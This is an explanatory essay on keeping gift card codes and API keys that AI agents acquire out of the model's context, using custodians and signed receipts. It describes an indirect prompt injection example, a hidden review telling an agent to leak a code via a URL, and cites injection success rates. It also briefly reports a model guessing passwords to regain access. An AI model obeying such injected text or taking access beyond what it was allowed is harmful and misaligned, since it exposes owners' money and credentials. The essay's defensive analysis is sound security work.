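# Keeping the secrets an AI agent acquires out of its sight, and proving they are held

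## What an agent acquires, and what a receipt has to show

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act, for example by searching a shop, running a program or sending a payment. Some of these actions return a secret. When the agent buys a gift card, it receives a redemption code, and when it opens an account with a cloud provider, it receives an access token. Anyone who holds these secrets can use the money or access they provide. In the purchase flows that sellers document, the model is usually the first to read them.

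The agent should be able to do its job without reading the secret, and the person who paid needs some evidence, other than the secret itself, that it arrived and is being kept safe. A separate component, the custodian, can meet both needs. It receives the secret before the model can read it, gives the agent a reference to use in its place, and issues a signed receipt that other people can check.

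### How a code reaches the agent

Bitrefill's *eCommerce MCP Server* documents a service that lets AI assistants shop at Bitrefill, an online seller of gift cards. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of offering tools to a language model.) The agent calls `search-products` to find a product, such as an Amazon card, and `product-details` to see which denominations are on sale. It then calls `buy-products`, which creates an invoice. Payment comes either from the user, through a web link, or from a wallet connected to the agent. The agent repeats `get-invoice-by-id` with `include_orders=true` until the status changes to `complete`. Finally, it calls `get-order-by-id` with `include_redemption_info=true`, and the response contains the gift card code or a redemption link.

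The last step is different in Base's *Bitrefill Plugin*, a specification for agents that shop at the same seller and pay in USDC, a digital dollar, on the Base blockchain. Its list of tools has no `get-order-by-id`, and the code comes back from `get-invoice-by-id`, the call the agent has already been using to check on payment. Base's sample configuration allows `get-invoice-by-id` to run without asking the user, but not `buy-products`. The user therefore has to approve the purchase, but a routine status check can bring the code into the conversation without approval.

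In the current version of a sample server for Bitrefill, an ordinary order lookup returns the redemption details after delivery, according to the notes reproduced in Glama's *Bitrefill Search and Shop*. An earlier version had a tool called `unseal_order`, which sounds like an easy place to intercept a code, but the notes list it as removed.

Base also documents a route that needs no Bitrefill account, and it works in a more interesting way. The agent pays through x402, a protocol in which a web server answers a request with a demand for payment and the client's software settles it. Afterwards the agent can ask for the invoice's status. If the request carries neither a session token nor a signature from the wallet that paid, Base specifies that the response has status fields only: the agent learns that the order has gone out and does not get the code. The code and PIN appear when the paying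 wallet signs a fresh challenge, and a signature from any other wallet gets a refusal. So at least one working shop already keeps "your order has arrived" apart from "here is your order". (On Base's default path the agent holds a session token that can unlock the codes too, so in practice the two often arrive together.)

Both companies tell agents to protect these codes. Base calls them bearer credentials and tells agents never to log them, commit them to a code repository or paste them in public channels, and to return them only when the user explicitly asks. Bitrefill writes "Codes = cash" in its own instructions for agents. It advises holding codes in memory and tells the agent to log the invoice number, product, amount and payment method of every purchase, a list that omits the code. This advice is sensible, but by the time it applies, the model can already see the code. Bitrefill's instructions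 also have the agent deliver the code in the chat at the end of the purchase. skills.sh's *Bitrefill CLI* (2026), a set of agent instructions for the seller's command-line tool, suggests adding a browser so that the agent can redeem the code on the brand's website by itself.

Gift cards from one shop are only the most convenient example of what an agent can acquire. Cryptorefills, a Dutch competitor, has also opened its checkout to agents, according to The Paypers' *Cryptorefills enables x402 payments for AI agents at checkout*. Cloudflare (2026) announced in April that agents can open Cloudflare accounts on their users' behalf, start a subscription, register a domain and "get back an API token". An API token or API key is a string that a program sends with each request to show that it may use a service.

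### The software and the parties

At each step, the model only reads its context, which is the text and images it has to work from, and writes more text. To get something done, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. So a code described as "returned to the agent" becomes sixteen characters of text that the model reads, and they normally stay in the context for the steps that follow. Many harnesses also copy each call and its result to a log, or to a trace, a step-by-step record that developers use for debugging, regardless of how well the model behaves.

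A gift card code is a bearer secret, meaning that anyone who presents it can use it without an identity check. Most API keys are bearer secrets too, so testing a stolen key gives a thief the same result it would give an honest customer. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* relays Amazon's account of attackers whose agents took keys from exposed AI applications, tested which ones worked, and pooled them to pay for more model requests.

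Five parties have a stake in such a secret. The agent obtains it. The custodian is a component outside the agent that receives, stores, uses and releases the secret. In products, it is often called a vault, a broker or a credential proxy. The issuer is the shop or service that creates the secret and will later honour it. The owner is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the secret belongs to them. A verifier is anyone who checks a receipt, such as the owner, an auditor or the other side in a dispute.

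One organisation may fill more than one of these five roles. For example, the owner or the company that sells the agent may run the custodian. A reseller splits the issuer's role in two. Bitrefill delivers the Amazon code, but Amazon accepts it as payment. Bitrefill can therefore confirm that it sent a code, but it cannot easily tell whether someone has since spent it.

### Three degrees of not seeing

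Saying that an agent "does not see" a secret can mean that the secret is absent from the model's context or, more strongly, from every file, variable and process that the agent's code can read. It can also mean that no copy has ended up in logs or traces. A system can achieve one of these and miss the others.

Stripe Projects is a command-line tool that developers and coding agents use to set up outside services such as databases. When an agent runs one command, the provider creates the resource and the tool fetches the new credentials into a local file, so the agent acquires secrets in the course of its work. According to Stripe's command reference, `stripe projects env` lists the variables' names with their values redacted. `AGENTS.md`, a file written for the model, also gives only the names. A model can therefore write a whole application by referring to each key by name, without any key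 entering its context.

The tool also writes the values in plaintext to a file called `.env` in the project folder. Stripe sets the file's permissions so that only the user can read it, which keeps out other people with accounts on the same machine. It does not keep out a coding agent in the user's terminal, because the agent normally runs under the user's own account. If the agent runs a command to display the file, the harness returns the contents to the model. Stripe's own guidance for agents lists reading the `.env` file as one way to get credentials. There is also an encrypted copy in a vault folder, but it adds little protection while the same values are available in plaintext. Removing a service does not delete the credentials that the tool has already written to the `.env` file.

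In that arrangement the key is not in the context, but the agent can still access it. The key stays out of the context only because the model has not yet had a reason to look for it. That reason could be innocent, such as a failed database connection that leads the model to check the settings. It could also be a prompt injection, which is text in a web page or document that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

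Secrets that the owner supplies in advance have the same problem. One of the two connection methods in Bitrefill's *Use with Claude Code* puts the account's API key at the end of the server's web address, which goes into a settings file in the user's home folder. The agent's code can probably read that file.

Logs need separate attention because they can record a secret without anyone deciding to reveal it. The sample program in Bitrefill's *Quickstart* buys a card and prints the code to the console, which is harmless in a tutorial. But if an agent runs the program, the harness captures the printed line and shows it to the model. If a scheduled job runs it, the line stays in the job's log for as long as the log is kept. A custodian might also keep the code out of the context and out of every file the agent can open, but then write the shop's entire response, including the code, to its own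 debugging log.

### A 25-dollar gift card

A single purchase can serve as the test case. An owner asks an agent for a 25-dollar Amazon gift card, which is also Base's own sample request. Suppose the code has 16 characters. A custodian takes the code out of the shop's response and stores it, and the agent gets a handle, a reference that stands in for the code. The owner first needs the card a month later, and then wants proof that the agent obtained a code and that the custodian has kept it. The owner's evidence is a receipt, a signed record that doesn't contain the code but states that a particular secret was obtained and placed in custody.

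Making and checking receipts takes four notions from cryptography.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same string. With a good hash function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that give the same output. The only known practical way to recover an unknown input from its output is to guess inputs and hash each guess.

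A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed a particular message. A valid signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

Public-key encryption uses such a pair to keep messages secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. A shop could in principle encrypt a gift card code for the custodian and give it to the agent, which could then carry the code without being able to read it.

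Entropy, in bits, measures how hard a secret is to guess. A secret with *n* bits of entropy is as hard to guess as one drawn at random from 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Sixteen characters picked at random from 26 letters and 10 digits give 36¹⁶ possibilities, or about 83 bits. Sixteen random digits give 10¹⁶, or about 53 bits. If the first four digits are the same on every card of that type, 10¹² possibilities remain, or about 40 bits. All three codes are 16 characters long, but the first has roughly eight trillion times as many possibilities as the last.

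### Five things a receipt might claim

A party that signs a receipt saying the gift card's code "is in custody" could be vouching for any of five claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The weakest thing a receipt can show is that some secret was delivered. The status field on Base's account-free route can show that the shop has delivered the order while the code stays hidden. A log of invoice number, product and amount, like the one Bitrefill asks agents to keep, doesn't show delivery. It records only a purchase, which can go wrong after payment. Base warns agents not to treat confirmation of payment as delivery; some products take minutes to arrive.

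Identity is the claim that the receipt concerns this particular secret. Suppose the owner asks for the code after a month, gets sixteen characters, and finds that Amazon rejects them. The custodian may have swapped the code for an old one or stored the wrong field from the response, or the shop may have sent an invalid code in the first place. A receipt for delivery would look the same in all three cases. To distinguish a swap from a code that was never valid, the receipt must fix the exact characters without revealing them, which a cryptographic commitment does.

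Possession is the claim that the custodian holds the secret now. A receipt signed on the day of purchase cannot establish possession a month later, because a disk may have failed or an operator may have deleted the secret since then. The receipt remains genuine even if the custodian lost the secret an hour after signing. To check possession, the verifier has to send a new challenge and get a new response.

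Validity, the claim that the secret still works, depends on facts outside the custodian's systems. The custodian might hold the right sixteen characters, undamaged, while the balance is zero because someone has redeemed the card or the brand has cancelled it. Only the party that honours the code knows whether it still works, so everyone else has to ask that party or try the code.

Exclusivity, meaning that nobody else has the secret, is the hardest of the five to show. Copying a code leaves no mark on the original, so inspecting what the custodian holds can't rule out other copies. For a gift card, other copies almost certainly exist. Whoever created the code had it first, and then the shop had it. Because `get-order-by-id` is an ordinary lookup of a stored order, the same account can presumably call it again and get the code a second time. Thieves may also reach the shop's stored records.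 The Record's *Crypto e-commerce platform Bitrefill accuses North Korea of stealing 18,500 purchase records* covers a March 2026 attack in which, by Bitrefill's account, intruders accessed records containing email addresses, crypto payment addresses and metadata such as IP addresses. Those data are not redemption codes, and the incident is no evidence that anyone lost a card, but it does show that purchase records can leak from a system no customer's custodian controls. An honest custodian can claim only that it has released no copy itself, and even for that the verifier has to trust the custodian's software and logs.

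How far these claims can be proved depends a good deal on the kind of secret. An API key is easier to deal with than a gift card code because it can be used repeatedly. Bitrefill's API has a `ping` call that answers "pong" to a caller with valid credentials. A custodian could make this call whenever the owner asks, to test that it holds a working key, though the owner still has to trust the custodian's report of the answer. A gift card may have no equivalent test. Some brands let a holder look up the balance, but where a brand does not, the only conclusive test is to redeem the card, which uses up the code. An owner who suspects a leak can also replace an API key. Stripe's tool has a command that makes the provider generate new keys, and if the provider cancels the old key at the same time, any leaked copies stop working. Base notes that digital goods are non-refundable once fulfilled, so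 the owner of a leaked gift card code can do little except spend it before someone else does.

A private signing key is easier still, and the gift card purchase involves one. To check that a request comes from the wallet that paid, the shop sends a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh value that Base describes as single-use and valid for five minutes. The wallet signs the challenge, and the shop checks the signature against the wallet's public address. This shows that the wallet holds the key at that moment, without revealing the key to the shop or the agent. A gift card code has no public half that a stranger could use to check an answer, so someone has to hand over the sixteen characters to use it.

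## Why the agent should not see the secret

The argument for hiding a gift card code from the agent that buys it has five premises:

1. Anything in a model's context can reappear in what the model writes, including its tool calls.
2. People other than the owner can influence what the model writes.
3. Ordinary software copies the context into logs, memory and code.
4. A bearer secret works for anyone who has a copy.
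5. Most tasks need someone to use or deliver the secret, and few need the model to read it.

If these premises hold, keeping the code out of the context removes a risk with few drawbacks. The drawbacks need checking as much as the premises do, because a custodian is one more component that can fail, and attackers have good reason to break into a store of other people's codes.

### From the shop's response to a theft

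*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) divides the exposure of a credential into five stages. In the first, introduction, a reusable secret enters a message, a file or a tool's configuration. In the second, propagation, copies of it end up in conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. In the third, the trigger, something such as an injected instruction, a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake by the model leads to disclosure or misuse. In the fourth, execution, the credential is used to do damage, for example to authorise a deletion or run up a bill. In the fifth, persistence, a long-lived credential still works for anyone who replays it outside the original session.

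The authors work for Corvic AI and test its vault in the same paper, but the chain does not depend on that product. It starts with a key that a user pastes into a chat or a developer writes into a configuration, and a careful owner can avoid doing either. Care doesn't help with an acquired secret, because the shop's response includes the code every time a purchase succeeds. Only software between the shop and the model can stop the code from reaching the model.

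Kenney and colleagues argue that a system can rule out introduction and most propagation by construction, because a secret that never enters the context never reaches most of the places where copies collect. They do not claim the same for execution and persistence.

The first premise is close to a description of how agents work. To be useful, an agent must be able to copy a value such as an invoice number from one response into its next tool call, and a code is no harder to copy. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a pilot with 18 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The model reworded plain-language values such as city names but passed on opaque values such as web addresses and dates unchanged, and a gift card code is at least as opaque as those.

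If a harness let the model read the code and then searched everything the model writes for those sixteen characters, it would stop a verbatim copy but miss the same characters reversed or split between two web requests. A model following an attacker's instructions can produce either.

### Text that strangers write

A shopping agent reads product pages, reviews and emails, and almost anyone can write those. Suppose a review contains hidden text telling the agent to add its latest gift card code to the end of a web address and open the page. If the agent does so, whoever runs that website can read the code in the server's log. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, calls this indirect prompt injection and describes it as a highly realistic threat even though the attacker can't interact with the agent directly.

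*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 percent of the total. Some attacks worked on every model, with success rates from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models do much better, and this is the most serious objection to the second premise. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety report from July 2026, Anthropic describes a test with 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers that refine their methods over many attempts. These are the results with extended thinking switched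 on:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, model alone | Scenarios broken, model alone | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is about the result in the last row. That result is impressive, and an owner whose agent only browses with those safeguards on has much less to fear than a year ago. But zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 2.3 percent, and even that bound rests on the generous assumption that the scenarios are a random sample of real attacks.

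In the coding row, more than 99 percent of attempts failed, yet the attacker eventually got through in 13 of 40 scenarios, so the choice of measure matters a lot. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely get 200 attempts and don't know the system they are attacking. But the coding attacker had learned its methods on earlier models, so an attack trained on Opus 5 itself might do better.

Extra attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if the attempts were independent. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on an older and harder test. At that rate, the formula predicts 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for a hundred. The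 measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent, probably because attacks fail in some scenarios however often the attacker tries.

A thief with no particular target doesn't need repeated attempts. Anthropic notes that one payload on a public page can reach every agent that reads the page. If 10,000 agents read it and each obeys at Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 percent, the thief can expect about 20 successes. That rate covers several kinds of harmful action, so the number of stolen codes could be lower.

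Not every agent runs on the most resistant model, either. On the same 15-attempt test, Anthropic measured 16.5 percent for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own products with competitors', but the gap is wide enough to matter to an owner who doesn't choose the model. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty for injections against working agent products. Beam's developer, Reflection, is sponsoring it with other laboratories, so they evidently still expect people to find such injections.

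Resistance to prompt injection also doesn't prevent misbehavior that starts with the model. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught a few cases of Opus 5 trying to gain illegitimate access to a service. In one, an early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out.

So the second premise holds in a weaker form. How often outsiders succeed now depends heavily on the model and its safeguards, and the owner would have to recheck that rate after every change. An injection cannot make the model reveal the code if the code isn't in the context, however often injections succeed.

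### Where the copies go

The third premise holds even without an attacker. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace called SkillsMP. They searched the instructions and code for suspicious handling of credentials, then ran the 3,156 skills this flagged in a sandbox with uniquely marked fake credentials. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions hidden in material it had to read. After reviewing the results by hand, they counted 520 skills that leaked credentials, 437 through carelessness and 83 by design. Of the careless skills, 237 leaked under attack but rarely or never in ordinary runs.

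Most of the problems in the careless skills (1,007 of 1,371) came from printed output, such as leftover debugging lines. As with Bitrefill's sample program, the harness adds this output to the context, where any later injection in the same conversation can reach it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both tokens it held, and Chen and colleagues confirmed in the sandbox that injected text could extract them.

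Li and colleagues found far fewer leaks of this kind. They scanned all 48,682 skills in another registry, ClawHub, and reviewed the 433 most suspicious printing cases by hand. Only 22 printed a genuine secret. From a sample of the remaining flagged skills, they estimated about 125 more, for a total of roughly 0.3 percent of the registry. The comparable share in Chen and colleagues' sample is about 2 percent. The two studies used different registries and different methods. Li and colleagues counted these leaks by reading code, while Chen and colleagues ran the code, which also finds secrets that appear only at run time. Acquired secrets appear only at run time, so the higher figure may be the better guide to how often they leak, though neither study set out to measure that.

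Both percentages understate the problem for the gift card. They count skills whose developers exposed a secret in the output by mistake, but the shop returns the card's code on purpose.

Some agents also keep a memory between sessions. Kim and colleagues list attacks that extract private data from such a memory and others that plant false information in it. An injection in June could therefore extract a code the agent read in March.

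Secrets can also end up in code the agent generates. An agent that has just received an API key and has to write a program that uses it may well write the key into the program. The best-known count of secrets in code is in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) by GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked secrets. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) on the hosting site GitHub during 2025, 34 percent more than the year before.

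The total is a vendor's measurement and changes with the vendor's methods. Kenney and colleagues, citing the previous year's edition, give 23,770,171 secrets for 2024, which would make the increase 21 percent. GitGuardian's current chart shows 21 million for 2024, which fits an increase of 34 percent, so the company appears to have recounted that year. Public commits meanwhile grew by 43 percent, so secrets per commit fell slightly.

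Many of the 28.6 million may not be usable, either. About 55 percent matched the known format of a particular service. GitGuardian identified the rest by how random the string looked and by the text around it, which produces false alarms. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, the tool standard that Bitrefill's server also uses, and confirmed that 2,117 of them, or 8.8 percent, worked when it found them. The true share is probably higher, since many kinds of credential can't be checked automatically.

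The count includes code written by people as well as agents, and most of the keys it covers were ones somebody already had. In August 2025, commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained 31 secrets per thousand, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per thousand, the same as for people. GitGuardian's figures therefore support the claim that working credentials end up in code in large numbers, but not that agents are still unusually careless with them.

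One of its smaller datasets gives better evidence of copying. In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from thousands of machines used to write and build software. GitGuardian analysed the secrets taken from 6,943 of them and found that each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, including settings files, build outputs and tool caches. Such copies accumulate as programs save their settings and results, without anyone having to decide to make them.

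Kenney and colleagues recommend deleting secrets from logs. This works well for credentials with a recognisable format, such as the many API keys that begin with a fixed prefix a program can search for. But a sixteen-character gift card code may look just like an order number or a tracking code, and a filter strict enough to remove every such string would also remove invoice numbers the owner wants to keep. Software that receives the code directly from the shop can identify it more easily, because the response shows which field holds it.

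### Copies that keep working

A copied secret does harm only while it works. GitGuardian retested credentials in public code it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that 64 percent still worked in January 2026. Replacing a key usually means finding every program that depends on it, and many organisations evidently put that off.

Many security engineers would solve this by changing the kind of credential. If a token expires in ten minutes and permits one narrow action, a copy in a log is nearly useless by the time anyone reads it. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, which presents GitGuardian's view, recommends short-lived, narrow credentials wherever a service offers them, with API keys as a last resort.

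This is good advice, and for some acquired secrets it makes hiding the value much less important. The first of its two gaps is that a short-lived token often comes with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new tokens when the old ones expire. The Google Workspace skill in Chen and colleagues' study printed an access token and a refresh token together. Letting the agent see only the access token may be safe enough, but the refresh token still has to be stored somewhere.

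The other gap is that the issuer decides what kind of secret to issue. An owner can ask a cloud provider for a token that lasts ten minutes, but gift cards aren't sold that way. The card limits the owner's loss to 25 dollars, but a single use can take all of it, and a thief's program can try the code within seconds of receiving it. Hiding the secret from the agent matters most when the owner can neither make it expire sooner nor replace it.

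### Tasks that need the characters

Most of what an agent does with a credential doesn't require reading it. When an agent calls a service with an API key, a program other than the model can put the key in the request. Kenney and colleagues' vault did this for a request to GitHub, and the agent's code contained no key. To deliver a gift card, the harness or custodian can show the card's code to the owner on a screen and leave it out of the text it returns to the model. This is compatible with Bitrefill's instruction to deliver the code in the chat if the chat software can display something the model doesn't receive.

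The word "most" in the fifth premise is a judgement, because nobody has counted such tasks, and there are exceptions. An agent that controls a browser through screenshots sees whatever the page shows, including a code it has just typed. A telephone agent may have to read a code aloud to a customer service line. If the brand rejects a code, the agent might look at the characters to check whether a letter O has become a zero. A seller might also send the code in the middle of a long email, so some program has to read the whole message to find it.

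Ordinary software can take over part of this work. A browser extension can fill in the field and blank it out in the screenshot. If a code is rejected, a small program can compare the stored characters with what the brand expects and return only "wrong length" or "contains a character this brand never uses". These answers leak a little information about the code. An agent that can ask any yes-or-no question can work out a code with 40 bits of entropy in about 40 well-chosen questions, so the custodian should offer only a few fixed checks.

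The telephone call is harder to avoid. The owner can allow the custodian to release the code for that call, after which it is in the context like anything else the model has read. A card bought in March and read aloud in April has still spent a month outside the agent's reach, and the owner knows exactly when the agent gained access to the code.

The claim of "little cost" is fair for ordinary tasks, provided that someone maintains the custodian, which has to know how each service expects to receive its credentials. In one of Kenney and colleagues' tests, a call failed because a key went into the wrong part of the request, though the key was not exposed.

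### Misusing a secret without seeing it

Hiding a secret from an agent doesn't stop the agent from misusing it. Suppose the agent holds a handle that lets it redeem the gift card, and an attacker injects an instruction to redeem the card to a stranger's account. If the agent passes the handle to the custodian, the custodian supplies the code and the stranger gets the money, even though the model never saw the code.

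This is a case of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. Someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write in a system folder. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its debugging output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. A custodian that obeys any request from an agent can be tricked in the same way, and so can an agent that obeys any text it reads.

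Kenney and colleagues accept the point. They rate each threat before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact for a score of up to 25. They are assessing their own product, so their unflattering ratings are more credible. They lower the threat from a credential with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority". They lower indirect prompt injection from 25 to 12.

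For a single gift card, a handle that can redeem it anywhere gives almost no protection against this attack. The agent in the test case doesn't need such a handle, because its owner only wants the code a month from now. The handle can be limited to letting the agent mention the card in conversation, list it in a receipt and ask the custodian to deliver the code to the owner. A handle for an API key that the agent uses every day can't be restricted as tightly, but the custodian can still refuse requests to unknown addresses, ask the owner to approve large ones, and stop serving the agent if something looks wrong. A thief who copies the key itself can send requests straight to the service, bypassing the custodian.

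Withholding the secret from the agent therefore protects against theft of the secret itself, but misuse of the permission it grants needs separate controls. An owner who installs a vault and drops the other controls could end up worse off than before.

### Many secrets in one place

A custodian that holds secrets for thousands of owners is also an attractive target for thieves. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to the secrets customers had stored for their applications, called Spaces. It advised affected users to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues point out that the disclosure doesn't establish that the intruders took or abused every secret, and that no model leaked them. It does show that one intrusion can force many customers to replace their credentials at once.

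GitGuardian's researchers found a similar weakness at Smithery.ai, which hosts more than 3,000 MCP servers. A single bug exposed a token that gave control of all those servers and access to thousands of customers' API keys.

The simplest defence is to hold fewer secrets at a time. The number a custodian holds equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays. If 1,000 codes arrive each day and stay for 30 days, a thief who gets in finds 30,000. If the custodian passes each code to its owner within an hour, the thief finds about 42. The owner then has to keep the code safe, and this defence isn't available to owners who want the custodian to keep a code for a month.

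The custodian can also encrypt each secret under a separate key and store the keys away from the data, so that a stolen disk or backup is of little use. This protects less against an intruder who controls the running service, because the intruder can use the service's ability to decrypt secrets for agents.

The third defence closes most of that gap for gift cards. As soon as a code arrives, the custodian encrypts it with the owner's public key and deletes the original. An intruder who breaks in later finds only ciphertext, which only the owner can decrypt, but one already inside can still intercept new codes as they arrive. The custodian can't decrypt the ciphertext either, so this defence doesn't work for an API key that the custodian has to use every day.

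Doing without a custodian does not remove the risk of concentration. Codes then collect in conversation histories, traces and log services, many of which are also central stores where one company keeps the records of many customers. Their designers wanted text to be easy to keep and search, whereas a custodian can specialise in secrets and delete them early. A custodian can also be small. If an owner runs one at home, it holds only that owner's codes, and a thief would have to break into each such custodian separately.

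On balance, the objection is a strong argument about how to build a custodian. Handing codes to a careless custodian that stores them all in readable form could easily be worse than letting the agent read them.

### Who could have spent the code

Suppose the owner asks for the code a month after the purchase and finds that someone has already redeemed the card. The brand, the shop and the custodian are all suspects. If the agent read the code on the day of purchase, so are the agent itself, any website whose text it read afterwards, the company that runs the model, and everyone with access to the logs and traces. Neither the agent's operator nor the model company can easily prove that it didn't leak the sixteen-character code.

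If the code never reached the agent, it can't have leaked through the agent's context or the records made from it. An investigator can rule those out and start with the brand, the shop, the custodian and the owner. The agent's operator benefits as much as the owner does, because it can point out that it never handled the code when a customer asks for a refund. The custodian comes under more suspicion, because it is one of very few parties that had the code.

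The agent can be cleared only if the custodian's records show that nobody redeemed the card through the agent's handle, and the owner trusts those records. The code must also have been out of the agent's sight from the start. If a routine status check put it in the agent's context even once before the custodian took over, no suspect can be ruled out.

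## Taking the secret out of the response before the model reads it

Software that hides an owner's existing API key from an agent has the advantage of already having the key. Varlock's *Credential proxy* describes a tool of this kind for developers. The tool starts a coding agent with dummy values in place of the keys and puts the real key into requests to the right service. It also searches the responses for that exact key and replaces any copy with the dummy value.

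A custodian can't search the shop's response for the sixteen characters of a new gift card code, because nobody on the owner's side knows them until that response arrives. To remove the code before the model reads it, the custodian has to recognise it by its position in the response or its general appearance. Otherwise, the issuer has to send the code some other way.

Software that hides an acquired secret must also save it. A tool that finds a copy of a supplied key can discard the copy because the original is still in the vault. But if it blanks out a new gift card code without saving it, the owner may have lost the card.

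### Buying on the agent's behalf

The most direct solution is for the custodian to make the purchase. The agent chooses a product and asks the custodian to buy it. The custodian holds the login for the shop, so it makes the call, and the shop's response goes to the custodian and not to the harness. For the 25-dollar Amazon card, the response might look like this (the format and the code are invented):

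```json
{
  "order_id": "ord_58213",
  "status": "delivered",
  "product": "Amazon gift card",
  "amount": "25.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "redemption": {
    "code": "K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H",
    "last_characters": "WZ8H",
    "barcode_data": "SzdRTTJYUlA5NFREV1o4SA==",
    "instructions": "Enter K7QM2XRP94TDWZ8H at checkout."
  }
}
```

The custodian's developer has worked out in advance which fields can hold secrets, using the shop's response schema, a description of each field's name and type. The custodian encrypts the whole `redemption` object, stores it and checks that the write succeeded. Then it builds a new response for the agent:

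```json
{
  "order_id": "ord_58213",
  "status": "delivered",
  "product": "Amazon gift card",
  "amount": "25.00",
  "currency": "USD",
  "secret": {
    "handle": "sec_q81vn4",
    "kind": "gift_card_code",
    "state": "stored"
  }
}
```

Only this version enters the model's context. The agent can tell the owner that the card has arrived, and it can refer to the code by its handle.

Deleting only the `code` field would not have been enough. The instructions repeat the code in full, and `barcode_data` is the same sixteen characters in Base64, a standard encoding that is easy to reverse. The `last_characters` field has a real counterpart at Genstore, an e-commerce platform whose gift card response includes both the full code and, in a separate field, its last four characters. Even those four characters make a code easier to guess. If a code has sixteen digits and the first four never change,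 knowing the last four cuts the possibilities from 10¹² to 10⁸, or from about 40 bits to 27.

Listing the fields to keep is safer than listing the fields to delete. If the shop later adds a redemption link to its responses, a list of fields to delete won't include it, so the link will reach the model. If the developer has listed the fields to keep instead, the custodian will leave the link out, and at worst the agent will lack some information until the developer updates the list.

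MCP servers can publish an `outputSchema` for each tool, which helps the developer write this list but doesn't necessarily identify the secret fields. Model Context Protocol's interest group on tool annotations has been discussing a proposal for sensitivity labels, but lists it as a draft. The labels would come from the server, so they would help only if its operator is honest and careful. Schemas can also be more complicated than before. According to the changelog of Model Context Protocol (2026), they can now use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, and a tool's structured result can be any JSON value.

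The owner has to trust the custodian with the readable code, and trust its developer to have understood the shop's responses. The owner doesn't have to trust the model or the harness with the code, as long as neither has another way to look up the order. At Bitrefill, an ordinary status check can also return the code, so the custodian has to filter the responses to those checks too.

Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a similar arrangement for payment cards. An agent asks Link, Stripe's digital wallet, for permission to spend a certain amount at a certain shop. Once the owner approves, Link issues a card number that works for one purchase. The agent can retrieve the card with a command that has an `--output-file` option. With the option, the command writes the full details to a file and, according to Stripe's *Link CLI*, replaces the card object in its output with only the brand,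 last four digits, expiry date and file path. Without that option, it prints the full number and security code, which Stripe warns can end up in the model's context and in logs.

An agent that runs under the user's account can read this file, just as it can read the `.env` file that Stripe Projects writes. The card number also has to go into a checkout form, so the agent will have to open the file unless another program fills in the form.

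### API keys in Stripe Projects

Stripe Projects uses the same approach for API keys. Stripe's sample output for `stripe projects add`, the command that sets up a service, shows that the command added four environment variables to `.env` and changed the vault file. The output doesn't include the variables' values, so nothing in it needs hiding.

Stripe keeps the credentials in its own Secret Store, in addition to the two copies in the project folder. The copy in `.env` is in plaintext, so this arrangement gives only the weakest degree of not seeing, in which the credentials are merely absent from the model's context.

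Stripe's instructions have become stricter this year. In May, Stripe documented an `env --reveal` command that displayed the values of variables. The later command reference doesn't list that option, and in the current guide Stripe tells agents to display only the variables' names.

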